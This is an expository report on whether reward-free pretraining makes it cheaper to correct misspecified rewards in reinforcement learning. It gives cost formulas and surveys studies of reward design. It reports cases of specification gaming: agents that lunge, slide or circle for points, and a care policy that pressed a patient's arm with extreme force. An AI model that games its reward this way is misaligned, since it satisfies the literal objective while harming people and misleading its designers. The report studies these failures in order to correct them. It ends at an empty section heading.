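# Does pretraining without a reward make it cheaper to correct a misspecified reward?

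## Rewards, policies and what happens when a reward is corrected

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a physics simulator or a room with a real robot in it, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The designer writes a rule that scores what happens and does not have to specify the right actions. An agent can score well under that rule and still behave in a way nobody wanted. The designer then changes the rule and usually trains the agent again.

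The amount of work this repeated training takes matters to anyone who hopes to fix an agent's behaviour by correcting its reward. One proposal for reducing it is to let the agent learn about its environment before it has any reward, so that each new reward needs only a little extra work. Whether this saves work depends on which work is counted and on what alternatives the designer had.

### States, actions and returns

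The example is a simulated four-legged robot from a standard test environment. Farama's documentation page *Ant* describes the robot as a torso on four legs, 75 cm tall, with eight motorised joints.

The state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. For Ant, the simulator supplies 105 numbers, including the torso's height, joint angles, velocities and contact forces. Strictly, these numbers are an observation, or partial description, because they omit the robot's horizontal position by default. An action is what the agent does next, here a choice of eight torques between −1 and 1. A transition is the change from one state to the next after an action, and researchers usually assume that only the current state and action affect what follows. Each action is one environment step, the usual unit for measuring how much data an agent uses. An Ant step lasts 0.05 seconds, and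 an episode, one attempt from start to finish, runs for up to 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds.

The reward function assigns a number to each transition. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) treats the reward function as what defines a task. On this view, correcting the reward gives the robot a new task in the same environment. The floor, the robot's legs and the physics don't change, so whatever the agent has learned about how its actions affect the state remains true.

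The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards it collects over time, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (five seconds, for Ant) counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, gives two reasons for discounting: we intuitively prefer rewards now to rewards later, and an endless sum of undiscounted rewards may not converge to a finite value.

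A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In current work it is normally a neural network, and one update of the network's weights is a gradient step, a rough unit of compute. The Q-function of a policy gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state and following the policy from then on. An agent that has the Q-function of the best possible policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state. But a Q-function combines how the environment responds with the reward the agent receives, so a change in the reward function can make all its values wrong. Successor features and forward-backward representations, the methods behind reward-free pretraining, represent the environment's response separately from the reward.

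### A robot whose reward needs correcting twice

The following example and its numbers are invented. A designer wants the robot to cross a room without damaging itself or draining its battery. Ant's default reward has terms for staying upright and for effort, but this designer starts with a simpler reward, forward speed in metres per second, and lets the episode continue after a fall.

The trained robot throws itself forward, lands on its belly, scrambles up and does it again, because this is faster on average than any gait. The designer corrects the reward by subtracting 2 for every time step on which the torso is on the floor. After retraining, the robot stays upright but gallops with its motors straining. The designer then also subtracts an energy penalty of half the sum of the squared torques, the formula and default weight that Ant uses for effort, and the retrained robot trots.

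The table gives the average reward per step that each behaviour earns under each version of the reward.

| Behaviour | Forward speed only | After the fall penalty | After the energy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunging: 1.5 m/s, on the floor 40% of the time, squared torques 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Galloping: 1.3 m/s, never on the floor, squared torques 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Trotting: 1.0 m/s, never on the floor, squared torques 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

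*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives a precise definition of misspecification. Let r be the reward that expresses what the designer really wants, which nobody can observe directly, and let r̂ be the reward the designer wrote down. Then r̂ is misspecified if the best policy for r̂ has a lower expected return under r than the best policy for r. Suppose r is the last column of the table. Forward speed alone is then misspecified, because it leads to lunging, which earns −0.3 per step under r when 0.7 was possible. The reward with the fall penalty is also misspecified, because adding the penalty removed the falls but gained only 0.1 under r.

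The definition is based on the behaviour that a reward leads to, not on how closely the values of the two reward functions match. A reward can be wrong in many places and do no harm, provided that the best policy for it is also good by the true standard. Very poor behaviour can also come from a reward that is right almost everywhere, and the same paper argues that changing such a reward on a few transitions may be enough to repair it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write the true reward as the designer's reward plus a correction term that depends on the transition. For the robot, the correction term is the two penalties together.

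Real cases resemble the invented one. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report having collected around 60 examples of agents that satisfied the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one, a simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In another, a boat in a racing game went in circles, hitting the same green blocks for points instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues add that a stronger training algorithm may find an exploit that a weaker one would miss. A reward that seemed sound can therefore need correcting just because the training algorithm has improved.

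Penalties for falling and wasting energy are also common in robotics. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), the reward for a four-legged robot named Minitaur is forward distance minus a weighted measure of energy use, and the training episode ends when the body tilts by more than 0.5 radians. *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data* (2024) uses a longer weighted sum, with weights of 0.42 on forward velocity, 0.11 on limiting sideways movement and 0.05 on limiting energy, and a fall stops the reward from accumulating. Both rules in effect penalize falling, because the robot loses any reward it would have received afterwards.

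In this report's terms, a reward correction is a change to the reward function made because the old one led to unwanted behaviour.

Designers usually write a reward, train a policy on it, watch how the policy behaves, then edit the reward and train again. Some evidence exists on how many times a typical project repeats this cycle.

### Online training, offline training and TD3

In online training, the agent learns from transitions it gathers by acting in the environment as it trains. In offline training, it learns from a fixed set of transitions, usually gathered by another policy. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the main difficulty of offline training, which is that value estimates can become unstable for actions outside the dataset. An online agent that overestimates an action's value will eventually try it and get a lower return than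 predicted, but an offline agent cannot act in the environment to test its estimates. A common compromise is to train offline first and then continue online from the resulting policy.

Many online algorithms also store past transitions in a replay buffer and draw random batches from it, so each environment step can be used in many gradient steps. Each entry holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Correcting the reward function invalidates only the stored reward. If the designer can compute the new reward from the other three items, the old data can be reused, although they may be unbalanced. A buffer from the lunging robot contains a lot of lunging and perhaps very little trotting.

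*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, the usual baseline in this field. TD3 trains a policy network alongside two Q-networks and uses the lower of their two value estimates, because learned Q-functions tend to be too high. It also updates the policy less often than the Q-networks and adds a little noise to the actions in the Q-networks' training targets, which stops the policy from exploiting narrow errors in the estimates.

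### Five routes to a new policy

Adding the fall penalty changes the reward but not the robot's policy, so the robot still lunges. A policy for the corrected reward can come from any of five sources.

- Training from scratch starts again from random weights and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the corrected reward.
- Continued training takes the lunging policy as its starting point and trains it further on the corrected reward.
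- Relabelling replaces the old reward on every stored transition with the corrected one and then trains a policy offline on the result.
- Planning with a learned model uses a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and searches its predictions for actions that score well under the corrected reward.
- Querying a zero-shot agent means giving the corrected reward to an agent that has already learned the environment without a task reward, and that returns a policy with no further training or planning.

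A zero-shot agent first goes through reward-agnostic pretraining, which is training on transitions from the environment before any task reward exists. Many papers since 2024 call the resulting agent a behavioural foundation model. Other methods also reuse earlier work: continued training reuses weights, relabelling reuses data, and planning reuses a model. A designer who has just trained a lunging robot already has the weights and data, so comparing the zero-shot agent only with training from scratch can overstate its speed advantage.

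### What a correction can cost

Papers most often measure the resources used for training in environment steps, but the time a step takes varies enormously. In a fast simulator, a million steps may take little time. On a physical robot that acts every 0.05 seconds, they take almost 14 hours of continuous movement, not counting repairs. Jeen notes that agents typically need billions of interactions to solve hard problems, so the data nearly always come from a simulator. Jeen also notes that an engineer can spend months or years making a simulator accurate.

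Compute is the processing needed to update the networks and, for a planner, to search through predictions. The number of gradient steps is a rough measure of it. The amount of compute per step depends on the method and the size of the network, so two methods can take the same number of steps but use different amounts of compute.

A zero-shot agent needs a set of reward labels, each pairing a state with its reward, to determine which policy to return. Labeling states for the fall penalty takes almost no work, since a line of code can read the torso's height from each stored state. It takes much more work when the reward depends on something the state does not record, such as whether a movement would frighten a bystander, because a person has to supply the numbers.

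Waiting time is the interval between the designer writing the correction and being able to observe the new behaviour. More machines can shorten the wait without reducing the compute, so the two need to be counted separately. Slow training can also use up human time. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, consider rewards learned from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. They point out that when each round of policy training is slow, designers may have to collect preferences in larger batches so as to train less often, and may then need more preferences in total.

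The fifth item is the human time spent judging the behaviour, since somebody has to watch the robot and decide that galloping is not acceptable either. Ten full Ant episodes take more than eight minutes to view at normal speed, whether the policy took a week to train or a second to retrieve. The method in the 2026 paper instead learns a reward from preferences over imagined outcomes, without taking any environment steps. Language models propose a small set of measurable features, and the method learns their weights from the preferences. In tests on pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving, the resulting rewards matched or beat those from methods that used real trajectories. A formula or a language model supplied the preferences in these tests, so they don't show how well people would judge imagined outcomes. Getting a policy for the improved reward still requires one of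 the five routes.

The routes also differ in when they use resources. Training from scratch uses roughly the same amount at every correction. Reward-agnostic pretraining uses most of its environment steps and compute before the first correction, when the designer does not yet know how many corrections there will be. The break-even number is the number of corrections after which pretraining has used less in total than the alternative, and it can differ for each of the five costs.

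## The argument, premise by premise

The case for reward-agnostic pretraining has five premises about how people design rewards and what a pretrained agent can do.

1. Designers correct rewards many times.
2. Each correction costs about as much as a full training run.
3. One model, pretrained without a task reward, can return a policy for any corrected reward at small cost.
4. That policy is good enough, or the designer can cheaply make it so.
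5. The designer makes enough corrections to recover the cost of pretraining.

The conclusion is that reward-agnostic pretraining makes repeated correction affordable.

No one seems to make the whole argument in a single paper. Researchers who study zero-shot agents assert that pretraining can avoid the retraining a new reward otherwise requires, but they are not writing about faulty rewards. Researchers who do write about faulty rewards mostly propose other remedies.

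### Who asserts which part

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, write that ordinary reinforcement learning requires retraining the agent from scratch, with many reward samples, for each new reward function. They add that an agent with a learned model of its environment avoids the retraining but still has to do heavy planning for each new reward. Zero-shot agents, as they describe them, are meant to avoid both the retraining and the planning and still perform well on any reward function. They imagine a user giving the agent instructions, such as to fetch an object while avoiding some area. They do not discuss correcting a misspecified reward, or how many rewards would justify the pretraining.

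If practicality is no concern, a zero-shot agent is easy to build: one could list every possible reward up to some precision and train the best policy for each in advance. Such an agent would respond to any correction at once, but nobody could afford to train it. The argument therefore needs both a fast response after pretraining and a pretraining cost that a real project can recover.

Jeen studies zero-shot agents to address a different problem. A simulator learned from limited data never matches the real world exactly, and Jeen wants agents that cope with the mismatch. Jeen briefly notes that solving several tasks in the ordinary way would require training a separate policy for each, and asks how far that approach scales. The thesis lists GPU hours for both single-task training and pretraining but does not calculate a break-even number from them.

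In the short position paper *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) make the complaint closest to the argument's motive. They coin the term "Alignment Waste" for safety training that developers can neither move to a new architecture nor correct without retraining, and they blame methods that learn the reward and the policy together. Some of these methods put people's preferences straight into the policy's weights, leaving no separate reward to inspect or edit.

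Malomgré and Simoens' remedy is a reward model learned from expert data, with no agent involved. A team of software agents searches for states the model scores wrongly, an expert reviews the suspected flaws in groups, and a patch repairs them. Automated tests then check that the patch has not created new flaws, and the cycle repeats. Malomgré and Simoens thus expect repeated correction and regard full retraining as costly, though they measure neither.

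But they make the reward reusable, while reward-agnostic pretraining makes knowledge of the environment reusable. For example, the walking robot's reward is already a separate formula that the designer can edit in seconds, so the robot has no Alignment Waste in this sense, but the designer still needs a new policy after every edit. Malomgré and Simoens suggest using the repaired reward in training or as a filter that blocks unsafe actions while the agent runs. The filter avoids retraining, but a robot that lunges would not learn to trot from it. The two proposals could work together, with an editable reward model supplying corrected rewards to a zero-shot agent.

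Work on automating reward design supports the premise that designers keep correcting rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes and revises the reward. The same paper weakens the premise that every correction requires a full training run. It treats the choice between starting from scratch and starting from an earlier policy as an ordinary setting, and the two methods it ranks highest both start from an earlier policy. Those methods differ from the others in other ways too, so the ranking does not show how much starting from an earlier policy contributed.

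### What k corrections cost

Suppose a designer writes one reward and then corrects it k times, so the project needs k + 1 policies. Let T be the compute needed to train one policy from scratch and t the compute needed to continue training an existing one after a correction. Let P be the compute needed to pretrain a zero-shot agent and q the compute needed to get a policy from it for one reward.

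| Route | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Training from scratch each time | (k + 1)T |
| Continued training | T + kt |
| Zero-shot agent | P + (k + 1)q |

Continued training includes one full run because the designer needs a first policy to continue from. The zero-shot agent incurs q even for the original reward.

Pretraining costs less than repeated training from scratch when P + (k + 1)q < (k + 1)T. Moving the terms with k + 1 to one side gives P < (k + 1)(T − q), and so

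k + 1 > P / (T − q).

This requires T to exceed q. The left side counts rewards, so rewards from other projects in the same environment also help offset the pretraining.

Against continued training, the condition is P + (k + 1)q < T + kt. Collecting the terms with k gives P + q − T < k(t − q). If t exceeds q, then

k > (P + q − T) / (t − q).

If t is less than q, each correction takes more resources with the zero-shot agent, so its total grows faster with each correction. It can still take fewer resources overall on a short project if P + q is less than T.

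The answer can depend heavily on which alternative pretraining is compared with. In an invented case, pretraining takes as much compute as three full runs, queries take almost none, and continued training takes a tenth of a run per correction. By the third correction, pretraining has used less compute in total than training from scratch, but it takes more than 20 corrections to use less than continued training.

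These conditions assume that the designer picks a route before training anything, but the designer of the lunging robot has already spent T. Continuing to train takes a further kt, while switching to a zero-shot agent takes P + kq, so switching takes less only if k > P / (t − q). This threshold is higher because switching no longer avoids the first training run.

The formulas also use the same t for every correction, although t probably varies. Changing the weight on energy use may take little further training, while replacing a gallop with a trot may take much more. If t varies, the total is the sum of the separate values of t, not kt.

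Counting k also takes some care because some automated methods, such as Eureka in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, try several rewards in each round. In one run on a simulated button-pressing task, Eureka generated eight rewards and trained a policy on each for a million environment steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. That one round of revision used eight training runs, and a zero-shot agent would have had to answer eight queries.

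Better first drafts of the reward weaken the case for pretraining, because they reduce k, the number of corrections needed. The method in *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) uses learned cause-and-effect relations to discard irrelevant reward terms before any policy training. On six unfamiliar tasks for robot hands, it needed no rounds of feedback to produce rewards that did about as well as those from Eureka and another iterative method. If that result carries over to other kinds of task, many projects may need too few corrections for any pretraining to save more resources than it uses.

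### Why each cost needs its own calculation

P, T, t and q must all be in the same unit, and the answer depends on the unit. P may be zero when measured in environment steps, as when Touati and colleagues pretrained their agents on stored transitions that other agents had collected. But an ordinary offline agent can train for a single reward on the same transitions, so T is zero too, and pretraining cannot save environment steps, though it could still save compute.

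If pretraining finishes before the designer writes the first reward, the designer never waits for it, so the zero-shot agent saves waiting time from the first reward onward whenever a query is quicker than a training run. The zero-shot agent can need more reward labels than retraining, however, because a query may require thousands of labels that people have to supply. Judging behaviour takes about the same time with every method, so T − q is close to zero for judging time, and even many corrections save almost none of it.

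A designer who can put a price on each item can add up the prices and compute a single break-even figure, but that figure holds only for those prices. A laboratory with idle processors and one fragile robot would get a different figure from a team with a fast simulator and a small computing budget.

It is also somewhat unclear what q may include. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, note that the usual definition also forbids "substantial computation" once the reward is known, but leaves "substantial" undefined. They propose a strict standard, under which the computation needed to obtain a policy must not grow with the number of behaviours stored in the model. Some methods that researchers accept as zero-shot fail this standard because they search through the stored policies. A designer therefore cannot infer from the label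 "zero-shot" alone that q is small.

### When the policies differ in quality

The break-even conditions give a fair comparison only if the routes produce equally good policies. In the experiments by Touati and colleagues, the best zero-shot method averaged 81% of the score that TD3 reached when trained offline for each task on the same data.

A gap of that size could mean different things for the invented robot. Its trot earns 0.7 per step under the final reward, and 81% of that is about 0.57. A robot could earn 0.57 by trotting at 0.87 metres per second with the same effort, or by trotting at full speed but spending about 7% of its time on the floor. The designer might accept the slower robot, but the second robot still has the fault that the first correction was supposed to remove.

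A fairer comparison fixes a level of performance and measures what each route needs to reach it. This can reduce T, because ordinary training may pass 81% of its final return well before it ends. It can also raise q, because if the designer has to fine-tune the zero-shot policy, the fine-tuning counts toward q, which may then come close to t. Di Ventura and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from the zero-shot setting because it produces policies that the pretrained model did not already contain. If no practical amount of fine-tuning reaches the required level, there is no break-even number.

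### Cheaper correction and safer agents

If the premises hold, they support the weak conclusion that correcting a reward becomes cheaper. A single correction made after pretraining is cheaper if q is lower than the cost of the alternative. The project as a whole is cheaper only if the number of corrections also exceeds the break-even number.

The five premises do not show that making rewards easier to correct will lead to safer agents. People worried about misspecified rewards usually hope for this stronger conclusion, but it needs several more premises, all of which concern the people and the rewards more than the training method.

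To correct a misspecified reward, someone has to notice the fault in time. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors watched recordings of trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings matched the benchmark scores fairly well for a simulated robot arm, with a correlation of 0.78, but poorly for assistive care (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). Two raters make a very small study, but the difference may arise because quantities such as contact force are hard to see on video. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

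A designer may also test a faulty reward and find no harm. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports on agents trained with nine faulty rewards in four environments. In one task, the agent had to balance economic, health and political costs. Giving health too little weight did not reduce the true reward, but leaving out political cost did, and the drop appeared suddenly as the agent's network grew. A designer who tested only the smaller network could have approved that reward.

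The corrected reward also has to be better than the old one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) examines rewards learned from people's preferences while a policy trains on them. Such a reward can seem sound because that policy behaves well, but fail to produce the intended behaviour when a new policy trains on it from scratch. A zero-shot agent has not trained alongside the reward either, so it may well be vulnerable to the same failure, which would give the designer a bad policy sooner.

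Finally, the argument holds only if the cost of retraining is what stops designers from fixing more faults. If they stop because they see nothing wrong, or do not know what reward to write instead, a lower q changes little. The automated methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gained less and less from additional rounds, probably because later revisions mostly adjusted the weights on existing terms. A lower q could even do harm where evaluation is poor, because a designer could try many rewards until one produces a policy that only looks right.

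## How often rewards are corrected and what a fresh training run costs

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experienced reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. This supports the premise that designers correct their rewards, but it doesn't show how many times they do so, and the case for pretraining depends on that number.

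### Thirty experts and a four-number reward

Booth and colleagues also observed 30 participants, most of them doctoral students, who had one hour to train the best agent they could on a small grid. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. Its score was the number of steps in a 200-step episode on which it was not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

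Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, or about three corrections each. They spent only an hour on a toy problem, so this is a poor guide to a project that lasts months, which probably involves more corrections. The rules may have raised the count slightly, because participants had to train at least three agents, although they could train the same one three times.

Participants had only four numbers to set, but 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave +1 for being fed and not thirsty, +0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. The order looks sensible, but the best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on every step. Most participants (83%) set their numbers by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% ever mentioned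 how rewards add up over time.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

In the same paper, the researchers tested whether a reward that works with one kind of training also works with another. They trained agents on 5,196 versions of the four-number reward with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

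Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 rewards that participants wrote, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Agents trained on one of these rewards stayed fed for about 46 of every 200 steps under one algorithm and for almost none under another.

Participants ran into this problem without knowing it. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had tried another reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. Their threshold was low, because they counted a reward as better if it kept agents fed for at least four more steps per episode with any one of the algorithms, but some of the differences were large. One participant tried a reward that kept agents fed for about 28 steps per episode,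 but submitted one that kept them fed for 0.2 with the same algorithm.

A reward tuned on one kind of agent may therefore mislead another. Suppose a designer tries many corrections on a zero-shot agent, because each takes seconds, and then runs ordinary training on the reward that looked best. If the two methods rank rewards as differently as these algorithms did, that reward may be a bad one for the final run. A reward written for ordinary training may also cause problems for a zero-shot agent. Designers often add terms to a reward just to help an agent learn faster, and 97% of the participants did so although the task did not need it. A zero-shot agent does not learn from the reward by trial and error, so such terms cannot speed up its learning, but they can still change which policy it returns.

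The experiments did not include zero-shot agents. They may also exaggerate the disagreement, because the score added up performance over all of training. A reward that slowed learning therefore ranked low even if the agent's final policy was good.

### Corrections in driving research

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reviews 19 papers on driving agents. Eight of the papers describe how the reward was designed, and in all eight the designers adjusted it by hand until the agent behaved well enough. The review doesn't report how many adjustments this took, but designers often seem to have stopped too soon. Of the nine finished rewards the reviewers could check, seven gave a higher return to a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked.

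A designer can calculate the two returns from the formula, find that fault without training a policy, and fix the reward before the first training run. Such checks, like better first drafts of a reward, reduce the number of corrections that need a new policy.

Knox and colleagues object to tuning a reward by trial and error until one particular agent does well after a particular length of training. They suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than any trial agent, and so use the reward under conditions in which nobody has tested it. They accept changing a reward when the agent's behaviour has taught the designer something about the task, as when the designer of a walking robot sees it gallop and realizes that energy use matters.

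### Fifty rounds of feedback, three marks

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) introduces ITERS, a method for correcting a reward through rounds of user feedback, and reports the number of rounds. In each round, the agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, and the user then sees its ten highest-scoring episodes. The user marks stretches of unwanted behaviour and gives a reason, such as too many lane changes. A neural network learns to recognize similar stretches, and its output becomes a penalty in the next round.

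ITERS ran for 50 rounds in a grid world, 50 on a simulated highway and 30 on a stock-ordering task. These counts overstate how often correction occurred, because the researchers set them in advance. A program stood in for the user and marked, on average, a total of three stretches of behaviour in the grid world, about four in the ordering task and 123 on the highway. Each task had only one fault to correct, such as a missing delivery cost, so repeated marks mainly strengthened a single penalty.

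The rounds were also short. Each continued from the previous round's policy, so the 50 rounds in the grid world took a million environment steps in total. However, Gajcin and colleagues had to find a suitable penalty strength by hand, repeating the whole procedure for three or four values in each task. In the grid world, the weaker penalties failed to correct the behaviour within 50 rounds, and the strongest penalty did not correct it fastest. This search is also a form of reward correction, but the round counts don't include it.

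### Automated search trains dozens of policies

A language model can write many rewards at once, but judging the behaviour each one produces requires training a policy on it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave a language model a task description and the simulator code that defines what the agent observes. The model wrote 16 rewards, and PPO, a standard online algorithm, trained one policy on each. The model then received the best reward, with figures on how each of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 revisions. The researchers ran five searches per task, each with five such rounds, for up to 400 rewards per task. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

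Later searches are smaller but still train dozens of policies. The standard search in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tries eight rewards in each of five rounds and so trains 40 policies, most of them for a million environment steps. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) compares six methods that each tried 72 rewards on walking tasks and 128 on tasks with robot hands, a power grid and traffic lights. *RF-Agent* (2026) chooses its next reward with a tree search, which, according to the paper, does not reduce the number of training runs.

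Most of these rewards are alternatives that the search tries side by side, not corrections of a fault that anyone has seen. In a search of five rounds, the model can respond to results only four times. But each reward still needs a policy, so all of them help to offset the compute used for pretraining. A project that uses automated search may need 40 or 100 policies where a person working by hand would have needed four.

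Many of those policies are of little use. Li and colleagues found that in a tree search on seven robot-hand tasks, 77% of the 684 rewards neither improved on the best so far nor influenced a later proposal. Their system lets the language model consult the record of every earlier run, including the failures. On the hand tasks, it did better after 64 rewards than any of the five rival methods did after 128. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a method that trains one policy per round used about a tenth as many environment steps as the others. It performed worse, but by less than the difference in steps would suggest. Better search can therefore reduce the number of training runs without any pretrained agent.

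Automated search doesn't remove the need for ordinary corrections afterwards. In the same benchmark, nine policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, but the two raters judged all nine unnatural. Ma, Liang and colleagues found in a separate experiment that a person's comments could help with this kind of fault. The language model wrote one reward per round, and a person described in plain words what was wrong with the humanoid's running. The humanoid ran a little slower under the final policy than under the one from the automated search, but most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred the final policy.

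### From fifteen minutes to ten days

The other half of the calculation is the compute each fresh run needs, which depends heavily on the simulator. The main advance of recent years is massively parallel simulation, in which a graphics processor runs many copies of the environment at once, so the agent gathers experience far faster than it could from one copy. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues described this approach in a 2021 conference paper, *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Ma, Liang and colleagues, whose reward search relied on it, report that it speeds up training by up to a thousandfold. One search of 80 rewards took less than a day on eight A100 processors, or less than 2.4 processor-hours per reward.

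At first, the fastest training used algorithms such as PPO, which discard their data after each update. *FastTD3* (2025) adapts TD3, which reuses stored transitions, to parallel simulation. It uses very large batches and trains the Q-networks to predict a distribution of returns instead of a single average. The paper reports success on humanoid tasks that earlier algorithms took tens of hours to learn or could not learn. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) extends the method to controlling all of a humanoid robot's joints as it moves over rough ground and is pushed every one to three seconds. It also averages the two Q-networks' estimates, whereas ordinary TD3 takes the lower one.

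Some simulated tasks take longer. Li and colleagues measured the average time to evaluate one reward at between 9 minutes, for a single road junction, and 134 minutes, for two robot hands handling a kettle. Most of these averages were below the "hours" they give in their introduction. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) report that a full run in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 takes about ten days on one A100 and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

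The table scales these times up to four rewards, about as many as each participant tried in the one-hour study, and to 40, the number tried in one automated search. The totals are for runs done one after another. The hardware differs from row to row, so the times show how long each project would need but can't be used to rank the algorithms.

| Task | One fresh run | Four runs | Forty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
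| Traffic lights at one junction | 9 minutes | 36 minutes | 6 hours |
| Small power grid | 11 minutes | 44 minutes | 7 hours |
| Humanoid walking, fast simulator | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Four-legged robot on rough ground | 1.9 hours | 8 hours | 3 days |
| Two robot hands with a kettle | 2.2 hours | 9 hours | 4 days |
| Racing in Gran Turismo 7 | 10 days | 40 days | 13 months |

Retraining takes little time when a person corrects a walking robot's reward by hand. Three corrections add 45 minutes of training, so a zero-shot agent that responded instantly would save at most 15 minutes per correction. Automated search requires much more training. Searching over 128 rewards for the kettle task takes nearly 12 days of training in total, although the work can be split across several machines.

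The premise looks much stronger in Gran Turismo, and some training runs have been even longer. OpenAI Five, an agent for the video game Dota 2, trained for about ten months. But in Gran Turismo, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues used full-length training only for the last reward. Before that, they trained agents on five rewards in each of four rounds and stopped every run after a fifth of the usual training. From the second round on, they also gave each new agent the stored transitions of the previous round's best agent. If time grows in proportion to training length, the 20 short runs took about 40 days of machine time instead of 200.

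The agents from the short runs had probably not finished learning, but their driving was usually good enough to compare. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward chosen on briefly trained agents may produce different behaviour after long training. Here, all ten final agents stayed within the limits on collisions and time off the track, and three finished races in better average positions than GT Sophy, an agent whose reward experts had refined over years. When a language model replaced the person who commented after each round, only three of the ten agents stayed within the limits, so the short runs needed that person's judgement to produce good agents reliably.

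Some physical robots can be retrained quickly. The 15-minute humanoid policies learn in simulation and then run on real machines, so correcting their reward needs no training on the robot. Retraining takes longer when no simulator is accurate enough and the robot has to learn by moving. At almost 14 hours per million steps, a search over 40 rewards with a million steps each would keep the robot moving for 23 days. Methods that need much less data can shorten this, and one robot learned to walk from three minutes of real-world data. The premise is most likely to hold for tasks that have no fast simulator and also need a lot of experience to learn.

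## Cheaper ways to retrain: the old policy, the old data or a learned model

According to Premise 2, correcting a reward takes about one full training run, but this is true only if the designer starts again from random weights. Reusing the old policy, the stored transitions or a learned model of the physics can reduce the amount of training needed.

### What carries over and what goes stale

Much of a trained policy network stays useful when the reward changes. Its early layers turn joint angles and contact forces into features that help with almost any gait, and its later layers coordinate the robot's eight motors well enough to push the body forward. A network with random weights has to learn both, starting from random movements.

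The value estimates do not survive so well. They still reflect the old reward, and training pushes the policy towards whatever they rate highly. Take the invented robot with a discount factor of 0.99. Lunging earned 1.5 per step, which makes its value 1.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 150, and the value of galloping was 130. The fall penalty cuts the true value of lunging to 70, but the network's estimate is still 150. In the simplest scheme, each round of updates replaces the estimate with the new reward plus the discounted old estimate:

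V_new = 0.7 + 0.99 × V_old

The first round therefore lowers the estimate only from 150 to 149.2. The error shrinks by 1% per round, so lunging takes 29 rounds to look worse than galloping, and the estimate takes more than 400 to come within 1 of the true value. Real networks update less evenly, but their old values also fade gradually.

An agent can sometimes use old Q-functions to rule out actions before it starts learning a new reward. Vora and Zhang (2025), in *Reward Adaptation Via Q-Manipulation*, use Q-functions from earlier rewards to compute upper and lower bounds on the Q-function for the new reward. If an action's upper bound is below another action's lower bound, the agent can drop it. They prove that this pruning never removes the optimal policy. However, the new reward has to be a known function of rewards the agent has already trained on. If a designer has trained an agent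 only for speed and now wants to penalise falls, there is no Q-function for falls to combine with the one for speed.

### OpenAI Five and its twenty surgeries

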